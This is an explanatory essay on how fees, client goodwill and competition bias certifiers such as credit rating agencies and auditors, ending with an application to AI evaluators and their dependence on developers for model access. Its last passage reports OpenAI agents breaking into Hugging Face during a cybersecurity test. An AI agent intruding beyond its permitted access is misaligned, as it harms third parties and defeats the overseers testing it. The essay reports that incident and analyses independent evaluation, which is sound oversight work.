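Sellers often use more than one certifier (multihoming). Bouvard and Levy cite a sample of 8,767 corporate bonds in which Standard & Poor's and Moody's both rated 99.5% of issues and Fitch rated 70%. In their model, if a second certificate is cheap enough, every seller that applies to one certifier applies to both. A good seller is sure to pass and gains from the extra proof, and a seller that avoided the second test would appear likely to fail it.

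The two certifiers now have the same applicants and earn the same profit, whatever their reputations. Neither can take the other's business by being more accurate, but each can still drive away bad sellers, who have to pass both tests.

Suppose that applying to one certifier costs a seller 0.2, made up of a fee of 0.05 and other expenses of 0.15 that the seller pays only once. Applying to both then costs 0.25. A single certifier would attract the most applicants if it caught about 71% of bad products. Two certifiers attract the most if they catch about 67% between them, because the second fee also discourages bad sellers. If one catches 40%, the other does best by catching 44%, but if the first improves to 48%, the other does best by catching only 36%.

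Under Proposition 4, each certifier's most profitable reputation is lower than a monopolist's, and it falls as the other certifier's reputation rises. Under Proposition 5, a monopolist that already blunts its test would blunt it further when a second certifier enters, so multihoming makes L even more negative. Multihoming can also give certifiers a reason to blunt their tests when a monopolist would have none. If the best available technology caught only half of bad products, a monopolist in this example would always want to look more accurate, but either of two certifiers might not.

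Outsiders may still be better off with two certifiers. Two independent tests that each catch 42% of bad products together catch 66%, more than a single test that catches 50%. Bouvard and Levy acknowledge that the effect on welfare would be ambiguous if both certifiers competed from the start. They are also more cautious in the abstract of their published version, where they say only that the range of harmful reputations "may expand" when sellers hold several certificates.

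### Publishing only the best verdict

Bouvard and Levy assume that buyers know which certifiers a seller has applied to. In practice, an issuer can often see a provisional rating and drop the agency without investors finding out. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

Ratings shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and that issuers choose which forecasts to publish. Suppose an asset is worth 100, and two agencies each independently overestimate or underestimate it by 10 with equal probability. The issuer publishes the higher forecast, which is 110 three times out of four and 90 otherwise, so the published rating averages 105. With three agencies, the average is 107.5.

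Skreta and Veldkamp asked why ratings inflation would appear only recently, when issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They suggest that assets became more complex. If the agencies agree about a simple asset, the issuer gains nothing by shopping around. But if complexity doubles the typical error from 10 to 20, the average published rating with two agencies rises from 105 to 110.

This kind of inflation arises because clients withhold ratings. No agency is being lenient, so none of the four terms in the balance causes it, and punishing agencies for false verdicts won't stop it. It misleads only investors who don't allow for the missing ratings.

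*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models a market in which issuers shop for ratings and agencies may lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency's information is right with probability e, and the issuer sees the rating before deciding whether to buy it. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others understand the agency's incentives. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability d. After a default, investors learn whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore it from then on.

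Nobody buys a bad rating, so an agency with bad news must lie to earn its rating fee. It lies if the fee is greater than e × d × L, where e is the probability that its information is right, d is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and L is the value of the future business it would lose if exposed. For example, if e is 80%, d is 25% and L is 40, the chance of exposure is 20% and the agency lies for any fee above 8.

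Competition can make agencies more or less honest, because a second agency affects both the fee and L. Each agency can charge only for what its good rating adds to the other's, so the reward for lying falls. But each agency probably also has less future business to lose. If L drops to 20, an agency will lie for any fee above 4.

Bolton and colleagues get a clearer result when they hold the agencies' behaviour fixed. Total welfare is lower when the issuer hires two truthful agencies than when there is only one. With one agency whose information is right 80% of the time, a bad investment gets a good rating 20% of the time. With two such agencies, it gets at least one good rating 36% of the time, and the issuer can hide a bad one. Trusting investors then buy too much, while the issuer sets a price that keeps careful investors out of the market.

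This argument holds only if there are enough trusting investors to make shopping for ratings worthwhile. Competition would also help if it made a dishonest agency honest, because two truthful agencies are better than one that always lies. Bolton and colleagues see Becker and Milbourn's finding that corporate ratings became friendlier to issuers as Fitch gained market share as support for their result.

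### Why resisting bribes takes high profits

Competition can also reduce the future profits that keep a certifier honest. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out how large these profits must be if clients can offer bribes.

In his model, a producer's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and buyers will pay exactly that much once they know it. The producer can sell the product uncertified or pay a fee for an honest certificate. Buyers discover every false certificate after using the product, and a certifier that has issued one loses all its future business. Each producer uses at most one certifier.

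Suppose testing costs nothing and the fee is 0.25, the amount a monopolist would normally charge. Producers with quality above 0.5 buy certificates. The rest sell for 0.25, their average quality. The worst producer would gain 0.75 from a false certificate of perfect quality, so it would pay a bribe of up to that amount.

The certifier has a customer half the time, so it earns an average of 0.125 per period if it is honest. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future business is worth 0.9 × 0.125 / 0.1 = 1.125, and it turns down the bribe. If two certifiers shared the market equally, each would have only 0.56 to lose and would accept the bribe, and no fee would keep both honest in this example.

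Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning one firm can provide it more cheaply than several. Competing certifiers cut their fees until one serves the whole market at the lowest fee that still keeps it honest, which is about 0.13 here. Buyers would not trust a certifier that charged less, because it would have too little to lose.

A certifier may need to charge more than the normal monopoly fee to stay honest. A higher fee reduces its profit, and therefore L, but it also reduces the bribe. When certificates cost more, some fairly good producers sell uncertified, so the average uncertified product gets better and bad producers gain less from a false certificate. In this example, the effect matters only for discount factors between about 0.854 and 0.857, where a fee of 0.25 is too low to keep the certifier honest but a fee of 0.29 is enough.

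In Strausz's argument, a rival weakens a certifier's incentives by taking part of its future business. In Bouvard and Levy's singlehoming case, a rival strengthens them because the less trusted certifier loses all its business. Competition therefore helps outsiders most when a certifier that loses trust also loses much of its business, and least when certifiers divide the market regardless of their records.

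Strausz applies his argument to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated auditing from consulting in the United States. He warns that the Act may make auditors easier to corrupt by reducing the profits they can expect from staying honest. But consulting contracts can also be the bribe, and Strausz notes the allegation that Enron gave its audit firm, Andersen, lucrative deals in return for favourable audits. A ban on selling consulting to audit clients therefore lowers both B and L, and it helps outsiders only if B falls by more than L.

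A certifier can also limit bribes by revealing less, as Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification*. If Strausz's certifier gave every product above 0.5 the same pass, a pass would be worth 0.75, the average quality of those products. The worst producer would then pay at most 0.5 for a false certificate, instead of 0.75. Outsiders would get a more trustworthy but less detailed verdict.

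### Paying before the verdict

The balance compares only future gains and losses, because it assumes that the certifier earns the same fee whatever its verdict. Before the financial crisis, issuers typically paid a rating agency only if it published the rating. Such an agency also loses today's fee, f, if it gives a bad rating, so leniency pays when

f + r × B > p × L.

In the earlier example, B was 10 and the expected loss from leniency was 2. With an f of 1.5, leniency is profitable for a certifier with fewer than 20 equal clients. If clients pay upfront, f is zero and leniency is profitable only with fewer than five clients.

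In the summer of 2008, New York attorney general Andrew Cuomo reached an agreement with Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch that required issuers to pay upfront. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, upfront payment makes truth-telling the only equilibrium, because lying gains an agency nothing and risks its reputation.

They point out that the agreement did not rule out further payments after the initial analysis, and that issuers could still reward a lenient agency with later deals. Upfront fees leave r × B unchanged, which is a serious limitation in a market with few clients. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals examined by the Securities and Exchange Commission, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. Upfront fees also do nothing about the problem in Bouvard and Levy's model, where the certifier already gets its fee in advance.

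Issuers could also still shop for ratings, so Bolton and colleagues would require agencies to publish every rating they were paid upfront to produce. In their model, an issuer that can't hide a bad rating hires only one agency, and competition between agencies drives fees to zero. Total welfare is at least as high as under the original agreement. But an agency that earns nothing has no future profits to protect, so by Strausz's reasoning it would be easy to bribe.

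Upfront fees may also reduce an agency's effort. If the agency chooses how carefully to work after it has been paid, and nobody can check, it will do as little as possible. Its rating is then no more accurate than a coin toss, and issuers won't pay for it. The problem is smaller if accuracy depends mostly on statistical models that the agency built beforehand. *Seller-paid Ratings* (Kovbasyuk, 2022) describes a model by Bizzotto and Vigier in which requiring upfront payment may likewise weaken an agency's incentive to gather information.

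### Publishing payments and early contacts

Kovbasyuk proposes public fees that depend on the rating. In his model, all buyers are rational, and a rater that earned nothing from sellers would be too cautious. A lower rating makes the seller charge less, so buyers get a better deal and more of them use the rater next time. A fee that rises with the rating offsets this caution. If the fee schedule is public, the rater can reveal exactly what it knows.

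If payments are secret, the seller is tempted to offer more for the highest rating. Buyers expect this, so they don't trust precise ratings. The rater can give only broad grades, because the seller gains less from buying a top grade that covers many levels of quality. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the top grade covers everything from 0.6 upwards, buyers value a product with that grade at about 0.8. A large share of products may get the top grade, which looks like rating inflation. Buyers aren't fooled on average, but they can no longer tell a product worth 0.65 from one worth 0.95.

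Disclosure stops clients from secretly raising the fee f and lets outsiders allow for the payment when they read the rating. It doesn't reveal B, because a fee schedule doesn't list the deals that a satisfied client might bring next year. Kovbasyuk also assumes that buyers and the seller have the same information about the rating and the product's performance, which rules out Frenkel's private reputation. American law requires less disclosure than he recommends. The Securities Act of 1933 requires underwriters, who sell new securities to investors, to publish their commissions, but Kovbasyuk notes that the Dodd–Frank Act doesn't require rating agencies to disclose their fees.

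European rules require a rating agency to disclose every issuer or security submitted to it for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer never buys an official rating. Investors can then see which agencies an issuer consulted but didn't hire. In October 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that issuers disclose the actual preliminary ratings, but it had not finalised the rule when Ronchetti (2017) wrote *Preliminary Credit Ratings and Contact Disclosure*.

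Ronchetti shows how disclosing contacts could backfire. In her model, an agency is either well informed or not, and investors try to work out which. An uninformed agency gives an entrepreneur a free preliminary rating. If the rating is bad, the entrepreneur abandons the project, so nobody finds out whether the agency was right. An agency that is unsure about a project can therefore protect its reputation by quietly discouraging it.

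When contacts are public, investors notice that the agency reviewed a project that never received a rating, and they think less of the agency. It responds by giving more good preliminary ratings. Fewer good projects stop at this stage, but more bad ones get funded.

Disclosure therefore reduces the net value of L, because being strict now also damages the agency's public reputation somewhat. Suppose the agency loses 0.5 in trust for each abandoned project. Subtracting this from the expected loss from leniency lowers it from 2 to 1.5, so leniency is profitable with up to six clients instead of four. Ronchetti deliberately leaves out the agency's reputation with issuers, which could strengthen the incentive to be lenient because issuers like good preliminary ratings. But her model has only one agency, so it also leaves out the benefit of exposing issuers that shop around.

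### Having a board choose the certifier

Upfront fees and disclosure still let the client choose its certifier. The board proposed under the Dodd–Frank Act would have removed that choice for the initial ratings of structured products. The Securities and Exchange Commission studied the idea but did not set up the board, and issuers continued to choose their own rating agencies.

Assignment lowers r, because a client's goodwill no longer helps the agency win the initial rating. It also prevents shopping for that rating if the issuer must publish it.

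But L depends on how the board chooses agencies. If it picks them at random, an agency with a poor record gets as much work as one with a good record, so it has no reason to please issuers and little reason to be careful. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, dealt with this by combining random assignment with independent re-checks.

The board could instead give more work to agencies with accurate records. The most trusted agencies would then get more business, as in Bouvard and Levy's singlehoming market, but clients could not reward leniency. Measuring accuracy from defaults would take years, though.

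Strausz's argument also conflicts with the aim of helping new agencies. If the board divided the work equally among three agencies, each would have only a third of the future profits to protect and might accept bribes that a single agency would refuse. Giving most of the work to one agency would make bribery less tempting but give new agencies few chances to prove that they were more accurate.

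## What credit ratings and audits show

Economists can look up which agency rated a security, who paid for the rating and, eventually, whether the security defaulted, but not what the issuer privately thought of the agency. They therefore have to infer an agency's private reputation, usually from how it treats the clients who bring it the most business.

### Why favours are hard to see

A generous rating for an important client looks the same as a correct rating for a client with good products. In the earlier illustration of Frenkel's argument, good assets defaulted 5% of the time and bad ones 30%. Suppose an agency gives good ratings to 20 securities from one large bank. If all 20 deserve them, one will default on average. If four of them are bad, two will default on average. But even when every rating is deserved, there is a 26% chance of two or more defaults, so a researcher who sees two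 defaults learns very little about whether the ratings were generous.

The financial crisis tested many credit ratings at once. Bae, Driss and Roberts quote a count by the economist Lawrence White, which found that 90% of the CDO tranches first rated AAA between 2005 and 2007 had lost that rating by June 2009. Failure on this scale shows that the ratings were wrong, but a faulty statistical model could have produced the same result without any favouritism. To detect favouritism, researchers have to compare how an agency treats different clients, or how different agencies rate the same product.

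To tell whether a rating is inflated, researchers need some measure of what it should have been. Some use other agencies' ratings, which may be inflated too. Others use the interest rate that investors demand, which depends on how well investors judge the risk. Defaults are the best measure, but they take a long time to occur.

### Clients who bring more business

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested whether agencies favour the issuers that give them the most work. Their main sample covers 672 securitisation deals sold by 157 issuers from 1999 to 2011. Because two or three agencies rated many of the deals, the sample contains 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency.

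They measured each relationship by the total value of the issuer's securities that the agency rated in the 12 months around the deal. To score a deal, they converted each tranche's rating into the extra interest that investors typically demand for that grade and averaged the results, weighted by tranche size. A lower score means better ratings. The average score was 10 basis points, or 0.1 percentage points.

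Large banks may get better ratings simply because they sell better products. To account for this, Efing and Hau compared how different agencies treated the same issuer. Over the period, Rabobank, for example, gave Moody's $105 billion of securities to rate and Standard & Poor's only $32 billion. Efing and Hau also allowed for the share of loans that fell behind on payments soon after the deal, and for guarantees that protected investors.

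Rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. Efing and Hau report that when shared business rose by one standard deviation, to about four times as much, a deal's score improved by 41%, or 4 basis points. The 41% is a difference in logarithms, which converts to about a third, so the effect is probably closer to 3 basis points. On a deal of the median size, $1.18 billion, that is about $350,000 a year in interest.

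All three big agencies showed this pattern. It was stronger in deals with many tranches and during the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Both results fit the condition for leniency, because favours are harder to spot in complex deals and a boom makes new business more valuable relative to a later loss of trust.

This is probably the best evidence for the view that a client's private opinion can outweigh outsiders' trust. Efing and Hau cite Frenkel's argument that a few issuers deal repeatedly with the same agencies in this market. But an issuer will also take more business to an agency whose honest methods suit its loans. If Moody's sincerely thought Dutch mortgages were safer than Standard & Poor's did, Rabobank would get better ratings from Moody's and use it more often, even if neither was doing the other a favour. The sample is also mostly European, with only 52 North American deals, so it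 provides little direct evidence about American subprime mortgages.

Some evidence suggests that clients' wishes could have reached analysts through a rating agency's commercial staff. Efing and Hau quote the US Justice Department's lawsuit against Standard & Poor's, which describes a 2004 memorandum that gave a role in discussions of rating criteria to "Client Value Managers", the staff responsible for commercial relationships with clients. The memorandum doesn't show how much any rating changed as a result.

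He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* that during the boom, investors demanded higher interest on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similar securities with the same ratings from small ones. The large issuers' securities from those years also lost more of their value afterwards. The simplest explanation is that large issuers had received more generous ratings and that investors suspected it.

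This result is awkward for the idea of a double reputation, because if investors were already discounting large issuers' ratings, the agencies' leniency wasn't entirely private. It is also awkward for the reputational-capital view, because investors' suspicion didn't stop the favours. A rating can lose some of its value and still be worth having, as in the earlier price example. The size of the discount doesn't show whether investors were suspicious enough, but the later fall in prices suggests they weren't.

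A certifier can also value a client's goodwill because of business in a different product. Efing and Hau report that Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez (2013) found that banks that gave an agency more securitisation business also received better ratings on their own corporate debt. Counting clients in only one market would miss this kind of influence.

Rating agencies also sell other services. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* contrasts them with American auditors, whose consulting for audit clients is restricted by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It also cites work by Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker, whose *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (2018) studies India, where payments for these services are on record. Agencies gave companies that bought their other services higher ratings than rival agencies gave the same companies. These companies defaulted more often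 than others with the same rating, and both differences grew with the amount paid.

The defaults make this study more convincing than most. These clients defaulted more often, which should not have happened if the agencies had rated them highly because they knew them better. But the study doesn't show whether the agencies were building a private reputation for leniency or rewarding clients who had already paid.

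Something similar seems to have happened with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) studied two ESG raters after Moody's and Standard & Poor's acquired them. The raters began giving higher scores to companies that were already paying the raters' new owners for credit ratings, especially those with closer business ties. The inflated scores were also worse at predicting later ESG news. The companies had become credit-rating clients before the acquisitions, so they can't have chosen the agency for its generous ESG scores.

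### How Standard & Poor's won back business

A rating agency's relationships with its clients usually change slowly, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. But in 2011 Standard & Poor's suddenly lost a whole line of business.

Standard & Poor's rated commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are backed by loans on offices, shops, hotels and similar property. "Fusion" deals, which combine a few large loans with many small ones, made up about a third of this market. In December 2010 the agency changed how it calculated whether a property's income would cover its debt payments. Its ratings used the new method, but its reports to investors still showed figures from the old one. Investors asked questions, and in July 2011 the agency withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close. The withdrawal delayed the deal for weeks and angered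 both issuers and investors. No issuer hired Standard & Poor's for another fusion deal until September 2012, when it published new rating criteria.

Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, used this episode to study how an agency behaves when it needs to win clients back. Their sample was 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014, including 32 that Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated. They compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches, so differences in product quality can't explain the results.

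Before July 2011, Standard & Poor's agreed with the other two agencies on every fusion tranche it rated. Afterwards, it gave higher ratings than they did. The table shows the difference in notches, which are single steps on the rating scale, such as from A to A+.

| Fusion tranches compared | How much more generous Standard & Poor's became |
|---|---|
| All tranches | 0.09 notches |
| All except those that every agency rated AAA | 0.23 notches |
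| From issuers with a large market share | 0.14 notches |
| From issuers with a small market share | 0.03 notches (not statistically significant) |
| In large deals | 0.11 notches |
| In small deals | 0.04 notches (not statistically significant) |

An average of 0.09 notches is equivalent to rating one tranche in 11 one notch higher. Baghai and Becker acknowledge that this effect is small, and that an optimist could conclude that commercial pressure affects ratings only modestly. The effect is larger when they exclude tranches that everyone rated AAA, where there was rarely anything to disagree about.

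The results for large issuers fit the view that agencies favour clients who can bring more business. But the estimates for large and small issuers differ by 0.11 notches, with a standard error of about 0.07 if the two samples are independent. A gap of that size could be due to chance, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

Standard & Poor's recovered some of its business. Its share of fusion deals fell by about 70 percentage points relative to its rivals' shares while issuers were avoiding it, but the gap narrowed to about 43 points after mid-2012. The published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), also reports that the agency eased its standards and that its number of deals partly recovered. Baghai and Becker do not claim that the higher ratings caused the recovery, because the agency might also have cut its prices or offered better terms.

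They also can't prove that the ratings were too high, because the new criteria may have been better and the other two agencies too strict. None of the fusion deals from 2011 to 2014 had defaulted by the time of the 2016 version, so they had no outcomes to check. They think leniency is more likely, partly because the agency's ratings of other kinds of commercial mortgage security didn't change in the same way.

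If they are right, the episode goes against two of the models. In the model by Mathis and colleagues, an agency with a damaged reputation turns down more bad projects to rebuild it. Bouvard and Levy's certifier also works harder when its reputation is poor. Standard & Poor's instead became more lenient. This makes sense if it had almost no fusion business left to lose and much to gain from the issuers, who decided which agency to hire.

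This case doesn't quite fit Frenkel's model either. Baghai and Becker explicitly leave aside the possibility that an agency has different reputations with different parties. Much of the leniency was also public, because Standard & Poor's published its new criteria and some investors told the press that the criteria were too easy. When JP Morgan gave Standard & Poor's its first fusion deal in more than a year, it also hired three other agencies, which some investors saw as an attempt to calm worries about Standard & Poor's. An issuer that uses several agencies can apparently get a generous rating from one and credibility from the others, so no single agency needs a double reputation.

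In 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission also barred Standard & Poor's from rating fusion deals for a year, and the agency paid about $58 million to settle a set of related charges involving misleading statements and failures of internal control. A lenient agency that described its methods accurately might not have faced these charges.

Chu and Rysman took a different approach to the same market. Chu's earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information* (2013), treated the hiring of agencies as an auction. Each agency's bid is how strict a standard it will apply before giving an AAA rating, and issuers choose the bids they like. Published ratings are then biased because issuers publish only the most favourable ones and agencies relax their standards to get hired. Chu used a model of bidding to infer what the agencies believed from the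 ratings they published.

Chu and Rysman (2019) used a similar method and found an important distortion in favour of issuers, which decreased after the financial crisis. This method separates leniency from rating shopping better than a simple comparison of ratings. However, they inferred the agencies' true beliefs from a model, so the result is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how agencies compete.

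### Fitch's growth and the disagreement about competition

Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's created a natural experiment in corporate bond ratings. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because it grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could examine whether Moody's and Standard & Poor's behaved differently where Fitch was stronger.

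Ratings got worse by three measures in industries where Fitch gained more market share. The two older agencies gave higher ratings, their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and Standard & Poor's ratings became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated above it. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. If 2% of investment-grade companies default, then about 15% of the riskier group default in the first case and about 4% in the second, so investors learn much less from the rating when Fitch's share is high.

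Ratings had become less informative in industries where Fitch had grown, but accounting figures predicted default just as well there, so Fitch probably hadn't just grown where default was hard to predict. Rating shopping is also an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated virtually every corporate bond in the sample that Fitch rated. They publish ratings of public corporate bonds even when the issuer refuses to pay, so an issuer can't suppress a bad rating.

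Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the future profits that had kept the agencies careful. This supports the reputational-capital view of how discipline works, but also shows that discipline can fail. It also resembles Bouvard and Levy's result for sellers who use several certifiers, since a company that used Fitch usually kept its ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. It gives less support to Frenkel's model, because those two agencies couldn't easily lose a bond-rating job to a more lenient rival, although an issuer could refuse to pay them.

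Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disputed the finding. They too used Fitch's market share to measure competition, but argued that hidden features of an industry could affect both that share and the ratings that companies deserve. When they controlled for these features, the relationship between Fitch's growth and higher ratings disappeared.

Becker and Milbourn had anticipated part of this objection. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and for trends common to all of them, and used Fitch's 1995 market shares to predict where it would grow later. The disagreement is therefore about whether those adjustments were enough. Becker and Milbourn's result alone is no longer strong evidence that competition inflates corporate ratings, and neither paper covers the structured products that failed in the crisis.

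Studies of other markets don't settle the matter:

- Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when Standard & Poor's challenged A.M. Best, which had previously had the market to itself.
- They also cite a study that found benefits from competition among equity analysts. The investors who use these analysts' advice pay for it indirectly, and the analysts make short-term forecasts that investors can soon check.
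- *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers governments' debt from 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient, but stricter regulation weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

Competition appears to have helped most where the certifier had been a monopolist or where users paid. Bouvard and Levy's distinction between using one certifier and using several may explain some of the variation, but none of these studies was designed to test it.

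### When clients leave a disgraced auditor

The reputational-capital view predicts that a certifier will lose business when outsiders stop trusting it. Auditing scandals are a good test of this, but in many countries a disgraced auditor also faces lawsuits, so its clients may leave because they expect it to go bankrupt. Two well-known studies therefore looked at countries where shareholders rarely won money from auditors.

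Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, studied the German arm of KPMG, which had audited ComROAD, a technology company whose reported sales turned out to be mostly fictitious. As the scandal came out, the shares of KPMG's other clients fell by about 3% relative to the market, with larger drops for companies whose investors probably relied more on a good audit. More clients than usual left KPMG that year.

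The fall in share prices is direct evidence that investors reassess an auditor's other opinions after a scandal. It also shows why an honest client might want to leave, since its accounts become less believable. The study can't show that KPMG was lenient with ComROAD rather than careless. Investors may also have been reacting partly to the news that a company like the ones they owned could be a fraud.

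*Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) reports a larger response. ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's biggest audit firms and an affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers, had approved the accounts of Kanebo, a cosmetics company whose managers had committed a huge fraud. In May 2006 the Japanese regulator suspended ChuoAoyama for two months, and about a quarter of its clients left. Large companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, as one would expect if the companies that most need investors' trust care most about their auditor's reputation.

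The suspension complicates the result, since ChuoAoyama's clients had to make other arrangements while the firm couldn't work, and some may have left because of the disruption. About three quarters of clients also stayed at first, although the firm closed the following year after another scandal.

These figures can be put into DeAngelo's calculation, in which an auditor with 100 equal clients refuses to help one of them cheat if the chance of exposure is above 1%. That threshold assumes exposure would lose the auditor all its clients. If it would lose only a quarter of them, the threshold rises to 4%. The smaller loss can still deter the auditor, but outsiders have to be four times as likely to catch it.

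Both studies support the part of the reputational-capital view that they test, which is that a certifier loses business when it loses trust. Becker and Milbourn also cite Covitz and Harrison (2003), who found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at Moody's and Standard & Poor's between 1997 and 2002. But the auditing studies begin with a scandal that was already public, so they measure L, the loss after detection, and not p, the chance of detection. Even if every exposed auditor suffered a severe loss, many lenient auditors could remain undetected.

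### Changing who pays the auditor

Observing certifiers provides only limited evidence, because the clients, the fees and the quality of the products all vary together. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) uses an experiment instead.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain factories to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as in issuer-pays ratings. The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half of the factories kept the usual system. For the rest, they made several changes together:

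1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual market rate.
3. Independent teams returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The repeat measurements gave the researchers a reasonably accurate answer within days, which studies of credit ratings lack. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where honest mistakes would be unlikely to cluster.

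Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently knew how to take accurate readings and did so when they were rewarded for it.

This is strong evidence that a certifier's incentives can corrupt its verdicts, and that changing them can fix much of the problem. It is weaker evidence about who should pay, because the experiment changed several things at once for the same factories. The central pool removed the factory's control over the fee, and random assignment prevented a grateful factory from hiring the auditor again. The repeat measurements made false reports much easier to catch, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose. In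 the terms of the earlier condition, the experiment lowered f and r and raised p and L.

The bonus for accuracy can't explain the improvement in the first year, because it hadn't started yet. The design can't separate the effects of the other three changes. If the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement, paying auditors centrally without checking them might achieve little. To find out, researchers would need one group of factories with central payment alone, another with checks alone, and so on.

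The experiment also doesn't show that auditors had private reputations for leniency. A factory could have learned from its own past reports which auditor was lenient, as in Frenkel's model, but it could equally have asked for a favourable reading when it hired the auditor. Random assignment would disrupt both, so the results don't distinguish between them.

Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney and compare readings. A credit rating cannot be checked this way, because a second analyst would produce another opinion about the future and might share the first one's mistakes. A similar scheme for ratings could have independent analysts review the evidence and methods behind a random sample of ratings. That would catch an agency that ignored its own rules, but would do less about one whose published rules were too generous, as some investors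 thought Standard & Poor's rules were in 2012.

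## AI evaluators: who pays them, who relies on them and what each can see

AI evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs that a model might act against its developer's wishes. The developer is the client, because it decides who can test a model before release. Outsiders include governments, businesses that use the model and members of the public it could harm. Few of them pay for the evaluation directly.

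Economists built double-reputation models for rating agencies and similar experts, so applying them to AI evaluators is an inference. The evidence is also much more limited than it is for ratings, and consists mostly of evaluators' own statements and a few incidents in 2026. But the same condition applies, so an evaluator gains from leniency when r × B, the expected value of the client's goodwill, is greater than p × L, the expected loss of outsiders' trust.

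### Four evaluators and their terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it gets "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that developers normally charge for.

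Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks for fair market value but refuses any payment that depends on the result, and any separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Apollo began with charitable support, including a $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

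Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a commercial company that runs simulated cyberattacks to find out what models can do (Irregular, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*). Its investors include the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital (Sequoia Capital, *Partnering with Irregular*, 2025). Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government and has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

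| | METR | Apollo Research | Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Donations | Fees, with grants in its early years | Customers and investors | Taxpayers |
| What developers give it | Access and free tokens, but no money | Access and a market-rate fee | Access and business | Access |
| What it makes public | Reports from which developers can usually remove confidential information | Selected results, with each project starting at the most private level | Statements about its work and incidents | Selected findings, including a technical report on problems in its own tests |

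The fees differ a lot, but all four depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

### Why an unpaid evaluator still needs goodwill

B, the value of a client's goodwill, is the profit from future fees plus the value of future access. If access is worth 4 to a paid evaluator and fees are worth 6, B is 10. With an expected loss of 2 from leniency, the evaluator gains from leniency if it has fewer than five equal clients. Without fees, B drops to 4 and the evaluator gains only if it has a single client. But if access is worth 8 to the unpaid evaluator, leniency is profitable with up to three clients.

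METR's finances suggest that it depends on AI developers more for access than for money. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Later that month it published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits over six days at OpenAI. METR could have paid for the credits itself with less than 1% of what it had just raised, but it couldn't have bought access to the roughly 1,300 internal transcripts that OpenAI let the investigators read.

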